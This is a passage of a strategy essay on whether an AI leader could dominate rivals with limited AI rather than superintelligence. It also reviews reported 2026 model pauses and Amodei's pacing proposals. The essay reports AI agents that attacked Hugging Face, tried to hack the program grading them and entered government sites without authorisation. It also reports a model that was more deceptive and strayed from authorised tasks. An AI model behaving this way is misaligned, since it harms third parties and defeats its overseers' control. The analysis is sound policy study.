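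Yudkowsky's standard is also stricter than some leaders would need. A pivotal act has to stop every dangerous project in the world, including small ones, while a leader might only want a few years of safety from one rival. One commenter on Raemon's post said an act that merely delays AI can count as pivotal if there is a second plan for using the delay. A six-year delay would be enough, for example, if the second plan would work as long as humanity survived those six years. Raemon had noticed people leaving out this plan. A leader that wants to dominate also needs a second plan, because a temporary lead is worth little unless the leader can turn it into something permanent.

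For full domination, the premise remains doubtful, because both the military and the economic route could leave nuclear-armed rivals able to retaliate.

Another commenter on Raemon's post thought the search for a pivotal act was a mistake because it replaces a messy problem with a tidy but even harder one. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, rarely by one heroic intervention. A defender of the concept replied that general rules about complex systems are a poor guide to an event as unusual as the arrival of AGI.

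The critic's point is also a problem for a leader that wants to stop short of superintelligence. Its advantage might come from many modest improvements, such as better hacking, faster factories and more allies, with no single capability being decisive. The leader would then have no obvious target to build towards or point at which to stop.

### Whether more capability means more risk

The best argument for this premise is that some dangers arise only once an AI is capable enough. An AI can't deceive its programmers about its goals unless it understands what they are looking for. Yudkowsky guesses in *AGI Ruin* that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after this kind of deception does. A developer that stopped early enough would never face them. But current models already deceive their testers at times, so deception does not require superintelligence.

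It is much less clear how quickly the risk rises. In a discussion below Arbital's article, Yudkowsky gave a probability of over 50% that a sovereign is much harder to build safely than a genie. He also allowed that almost all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything you specify, in which case a sovereign might be only 1% harder. Most of the risk would then come with the first powerful system, and a leader that stopped there would give up a lot of capability for very little safety.

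How dangerous an AI is also depends on many factors besides its capability, as a commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* points out. The commenter adds that treating capability as a single number is an obvious simplification. An AI that controls weapons and has internet access could be riskier than a more capable one that only proves theorems on an isolated computer.

A leader that wants to dominate its rivals would use its AI for hacking, targeting and persuasion, where mistakes or disobedience do the most harm. Yudkowsky compares an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless it is designed not to. Being weaker than a superintelligence does not make such a system safe. It might even be more inclined to rebel than a stronger AI if, as in Shulman's inequality, it expects a rival AI to overtake it.

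The premise is probably true as a general tendency, at least for two systems doing the same job. Nobody has measured how much risk a leader would avoid by stopping at a particular level of capability.

### Whether a developer can stop at the right level

Arbital's *Limited AGI* explains why it is hard to give an AI only selected abilities. A general system does not have separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers can't set its ability in each area to a different level. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky similarly says that nobody can build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones. This objection is weaker for a narrow task such as recognising missile launchers.

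A second obstacle is that greater ability helps with nearly any goal. An AI given a difficult task may therefore try to become more capable or gain more resources, even if nobody asked it to. According to Arbital, designers would have to prevent this "all over the place". They would also have to avoid accidentally building more capability than the strategy needs.

MIRI's Rob Bensinger warned developers against relying on an AI's weakness to keep it safe. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, he explains that some readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was recommending the bare minimum of safety work. MIRI meant that developers should work as hard as possible on safety and aim for as little capability as possible. A good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out to be much smarter than its developers intended.

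A reader asked whether a developer with an unsolved safety problem could run its system at a scale too small for the problem to show up. Bensinger replied that a developer that had to rely heavily on this with its first AGI was "probably in a really bad state". He preferred an AI that does not look for harmful solutions to one that looks for them but lacks the hardware to find them. If he is right, aiming for less capability saves a developer much less safety work than it might hope.

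Keeping people in charge of a limited AI also slows it down. In the discussion below *Task-directed AGI*, Paul Christiano objected that a genie would need a person to take part in every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. Suppose a leader runs a million AIs and each asks one question a day that takes a person ten minutes to answer. The leader would need about 21,000 people working eight-hour days to answer them all. Christiano preferred an AI that predicts what its users would say and asks them only occasionally. That would save most of the labour, but the leader would depend on the AI's predictions being right.

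### Whether the leader can hold its advantage

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to greatly improve humanity's ability to make AI safe but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. He doubts it would last long. A leader that wants to dominate while stopping short of superintelligence needs a similar window, in which its AI is powerful enough for the strategy but not too powerful to control.

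Suppose the strategy requires a capability of 60 on some scale, and the leader can control any AI below 80. If rivals' progress raises the requirement by 10 points a year and safety research raises the limit by 5, the 20-point gap closes after four years, and the leader can no longer control an AI capable enough for the strategy. If safety research raises the limit as fast as rivals raise the requirement, the gap stays open. The leader can keep it open by slowing its rivals or by learning to control stronger AI.

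If it can do neither, the leader has to keep upgrading its AI to stay ahead as its rivals' defences improve, so it will have slowed development rather than stopped it. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first actor gaining the capability to destroy the world, five others will have it. Each upgrade brings a new chance of losing control. If each carries a 5% risk, ten carry a total risk of about 40%, assuming the risks are independent.

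A plan to stop rivals by force can also make them harder to stop. In the post *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch argues that planning to shut down every other AGI project harms the institutions that adopt such a plan, even if they never carry it out. When a commenter replied that getting all the major governments to act together would be even harder, Critch said the plan itself would cause fear and panic in other laboratories long before the act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) adds that the plan would attract employees who are willing to break laws and cross borders for what they think is the greater good. One of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

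Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which many companies and states each do part of the work. In his example, they make the internet far more secure and install devices that can disable any hardware running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

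Critch's process would be of little use to a leader that wanted to dominate alone, because it would have to share power with those who shared the work. But Critch's point about fear applies even more to such a leader than to a laboratory that only wants to prevent a disaster.

The leader might offer its rivals a deal instead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reviews the views of people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world. Some of them hope the winner would use its position to bring other countries into a non-proliferation agreement without attacking anyone. Aschenbrenner, for example, would have the United States promise to share the benefits of AI and not to interfere in its rivals' affairs. A leader with a limited AI would have less to bargain with, because its rivals could still hope to overtake it.

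A leader also has to stay stable at home to keep its advantage. Amadori and colleagues note that a state might win an AI race and still be unable to do this. Officials, officers and company directors would have good reason to fight over a system that could control the world.

### When stopping is better than pushing on

A simple calculation shows how the premises interact. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the leader values dominance at 1, ending up without dominance at 0.4, and losing control of its AI at 0. If it stops, it has a 5% risk of losing control and otherwise a 30% chance of dominance. If it pushes on towards superintelligence, it has a risk x of losing control and otherwise an 80% chance of dominance. The expected values are:

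Stopping: 0.95 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.551

Pushing on: (1 − x) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.88 × (1 − x)

The two are equal when 1 − x is 0.551 / 0.88, or about 0.63, so pushing on is better if x is below about 37%. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of stopping | Pushing on is better if x is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.55 | 37% |
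| The limited AI has a 60% chance of bringing dominance | 0.72 | 18% |
| Stopping carries a 20% risk of losing control | 0.46 | 47% |
| Rivals' progress cuts the value of no dominance to 0.1 | 0.35 | 57% |
| An agreement with rivals raises the value of no dominance to 0.8 | 0.82 | 15% |

The acceptable risk depends most on whether rivals keep improving their AI. If they do, a leader without dominance may end up dominated by someone else, or in a world where another developer loses control of its AI. This lowers the value of no dominance from 0.4 to 0.1, so the leader should accept a risk of up to 57%. If rivals have also stopped, the leader can live fairly well without dominance and should continue only if the risk is below 15%.

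People with extreme views about x would make the same choice in every row. Someone who puts it at 10% would push on. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and someone who agrees with him would stop. A leader who puts x at 45% would stop in the original example but push on once rivals had cut the value of no dominance to 0.1. For anyone in this middle range, stopping depends on restraining rivals.

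Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal act if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That gamble would be indefensible for a leader with a safe alternative, but Yudkowsky thinks there isn't one, because he expects somebody else to build an AI soon that kills everybody.

The leader could restrain its rivals by force or by agreement. Using force would require a limited AI strong enough to stop every serious competitor, which is close to what Yudkowsky thinks no safe AI could do. Under an agreement, the leader would probably have to accept inspections and limits on its own AI. Carlsmith argues in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that developers need restraint because safety progress takes time. An agreement could give everyone that time, but a leader would find it hard to sign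 one while planning to dominate the other signatories.

### Growing aims and the harm of domination

A leader that could stop at a chosen level of AI capability might later expand its aims. In Korea in 1950, American-led forces fought to push the North Korean army back across the 38th parallel. When that succeeded, they tried to unite the country, and China entered the war. A leader that had used AI to shut down a rival's AI projects might likewise demand changes to the rival's trade policy, armed forces and eventually government. Each new aim could require more capable AI than the level the leader originally chose.

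Limited AI makes this temptation last longer. According to *Task-directed AGI*, a sovereign creates moral hazard mainly while people are building it, because afterwards it pursues its goals without further orders. A genie's users face the temptation every time they give it an order. The American nuclear monopoly is only weak evidence that leaders can resist, because the United States probably could not have conquered the world with its early bombs.

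Domination by people could also be a catastrophe, even if the AI works perfectly. Barnett and Scher include a stable global authoritarian regime among the outcomes they most want to avoid. They also ask how little a victorious United States could interfere in other countries while keeping the world stable, and give AI-enabled surveillance as an example of such interference. Amadori and colleagues quote Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that such surveillance could support "an unshakable totalitarian regime".

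Advocates of an American lead expect democracies to use that lead more gently. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hopes for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. But a democratic government that no longer needed its citizens' work or its soldiers' consent would have fewer reasons to remain democratic. Limiting the AI's capability does not reduce this risk and might increase it, because an AI that is easier to control is also more useful to a tyrant.

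The leader's calculation leaves out what everyone else wants. Suppose people in other countries value the leader's dominance at only 0.2, and the other outcomes at 0.4 and 0 as before. For them, the leader's stopping short is worth about 0.32, and its pushing on is worth at most 0.24, even with no risk of losing control. They would get 0.4 if the leader never sought dominance. They would have reason to support its attempt only if they expected a worse ruler or an uncontrolled AI to dominate otherwise.

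## What leading developers have held back, and why

AI companies held back models several times in 2026, but this does not by itself show that a leader would stop short of superintelligence. A company can restrict who may use a model, delay its release, or slow the growth of its AI's capability, and still be heading for superintelligence. Only a company that stopped because its AI could already do what its strategy requires would be following the plan of building no more AI than it needs.

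News reports sometimes confuse delays to training with delays to release. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the training of its next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described this as a delay to the release of the company's latest model. Anthropic had separately paused the release of new frontier models because its tools for detecting misuse were not yet good enough.

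### Restricting who may use a model

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its leap in hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to use it to secure their own software. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use. This model had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

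Restricting access can serve strategy as well as safety, because it keeps a capability from rivals while a few chosen users benefit from it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports in June that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The same month, the Commerce Department cited unspecified national security concerns when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. This looks more like a state guarding an advantage than a company worrying about accidents. But Anthropic kept building stronger models, so it had not decided that the existing ones were enough.

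Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring. Other restrictions have more ordinary causes. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because it was short of computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

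### Delaying a release

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, shortly before its planned October release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

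A delayed release costs the developer sales but does not have to slow its research, since its staff may still be able to use the model. The delay also keeps rivals from distilling the model.

### Slowing the growth of capability

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in late summer. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. One was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The other was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. By 11 September, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra.

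The next pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had gained limited internet access, and OpenAI had disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

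KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI has paused training twice in three months. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the August one stopped only part of the training.

The Chinese company Moonshot held back only its model's hacking ability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

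Moonshot's decision to leave material out of training counts as slowing the growth of capability, though only in one field. Moonshot came closer than any other developer discussed here to choosing how capable its AI should be, and the result shows how hard that is. Even without the material, the model roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British AI Security Institute's tests. Moonshot also published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough computers can now train the model on the omitted material.

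### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Anthropic had been discussing a wider slowdown since June, when it suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. It said the leading laboratories would all have to take part and prove they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant it and thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Manton Reece quotes its main point, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

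In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI.

Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face incident. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, which he estimated could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a swarm would not need to be superintelligent, because the danger would come from its hacking ability and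 its numbers.

He thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous AI behaves. Current models can, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
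2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside groups would start this work.

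### The speed limit on self-improvement

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, explains that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start to train it or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
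2. Government or licensed outside testers examine models and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Developers wait for a fixed period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Above certain capability thresholds, developers may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

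The fifth principle comes closest to setting a stopping point. But the thresholds are conditional, so a developer whose safeguards kept up could go on to build superintelligence.

The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Companies already use AI for many routine parts of AI development, so a ban on all self-improvement would be hard to define. A waiting period avoids this problem by limiting only how soon each new model can be used for AI development. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency increase this (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

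If every model has to wait 90 days before helping to build its successor, developers can produce at most four generations of models a year this way. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26, not counting training time.

Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra progress the new model would have made possible. Over a 14-day wait, they would lose the equivalent of 3.5 days of progress at the old pace if the new model made research 25% faster, and 126 days if it made research ten times faster. The rule would therefore barely affect ordinary development but would slow an intelligence explosion.

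It would also be hard to enforce. Anthropic's version lets safety and security researchers use the new model immediately, and much of their work could make later models more capable. A method that gets an AI to follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it better at long tasks.

### What Anthropic did by itself

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei describes as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the wait he recommends, and presents it as a sign of the pressure to keep pace with competitors. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

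Anthropic used the six-week pause partly to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. These moves may slow its capability research for longer than the pause does.

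Anthropic was developing AI very quickly before it began to slow down. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress that year as in the previous one.

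### The lead over China

Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would overtake a slower United States "absolutely correct". In the September essay, he argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. If they slowed more, Chinese projects could pull ahead, take the alignment risks American companies were avoiding, and perhaps "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In Part 2, he calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

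The size of the lead therefore limits how much time developers can spend on safety. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Amodei also wants one or two extra years for alignment research, which is at least as long as the whole lead. American laboratories could take that time and stay ahead only if China also slowed down or fell further behind, so he supports both talks with China and tighter export controls.

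Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that even a limited slowdown would forfeit the race. In his view, a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and Amodei's plan threatens both. Leavy notes that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. The open-weight route does not require superintelligence, but downloads give the developer much less control than he suggests, since it can't switch off a model that users run on their own computers. His argument about superintelligence is stronger against a long slowdown than against one of a few weeks, which would use up only a small part of the lead.

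Other critics think Amodei has not shown why the lead matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it leads in, how large the lead is and how long it will last. A better model does not by itself produce drones, which also need minerals, factories and trained soldiers. Bauschard also points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes the same AI would obey the Chinese government when he discusses China.

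The drones Amodei describes would give China subnuclear dominance at most, not a decisive strategic advantage, though there could still be good reasons to fear that, especially in Taiwan. Bauschard adds that if China saw the United States gaining an overwhelming lead, it might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before it was too late.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. On that view, the lead is a reason to slow down, since slowing down would be too risky for a country without one.

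### Whether the measures are too weak

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. If six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during the waits.

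By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year that Amodei says would make a big difference. His legislative proposal might therefore achieve what he wants, but Anthropic's experiment falls far short. Real delays would be shorter, because older models would continue doing research.

Mowshowitz calls even the safety standards Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". If he is right, extra time helps only when developers use it to meet a higher standard. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should set its own pace, since Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks listen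 to their supervisors because the government can punish them. The legislation proposed in Part 2 would partly address this objection by letting testers block training.

### Whether anyone has stopped because it had enough

None of these cases shows a developer stopping because its AI was good enough for a strategic aim. OpenAI and Anthropic both tied their delays to better safeguards, and OpenAI resumed training within two weeks of its September pause. Moonshot gave up some hacking ability to prevent misuse, whereas a company that wanted a crucial capability in cyberwarfare would do the opposite.

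A developer that believed it had a decisive capability might not announce it, so its stated reasons for holding a model back are not conclusive, but its behaviour would be harder to disguise. It would probably stop training larger models, use the chips to run more copies of its current one, and keep that model away from rivals even after fixing its safety problems. It would also have little reason to invite outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have done almost the opposite. A secret government project might behave differently, and we can learn little about one from companies' public announcements.

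Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closest to proposing a fixed stopping point. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they want limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. But they expect these limits to change over time, and the limits would cap how smart a superintelligence could become. They want the limits so that people keep control of their own future, not because a less capable AI would be enough to gain a decisive advantage.

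### What commercial pressure means for a longer stop

Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company went public. This is weak evidence that investors would accept a long delay, because this one lasted only six weeks. Nolan mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might also have moved the price.

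A longer stop would lose Anthropic far more of its lead, because its American competitors are usually no more than a few months behind. Even a six-week halt would halve its lead over a competitor three months behind. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic wants.

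A company that stopped at human-level AI might do well at first, because it would save the cost of training a better model and could sell more copies of its existing one. But once a competitor had a better model, customers could switch, and the company would lose the income it needed to turn its AI workforce into a lasting economic lead. A government that paid for its own AI project would not depend on customers, though it would still have to worry about foreign rivals. For a company, stopping for long is realistic mainly if the law makes its competitors stop too, and then stopping would give it no special advantage.
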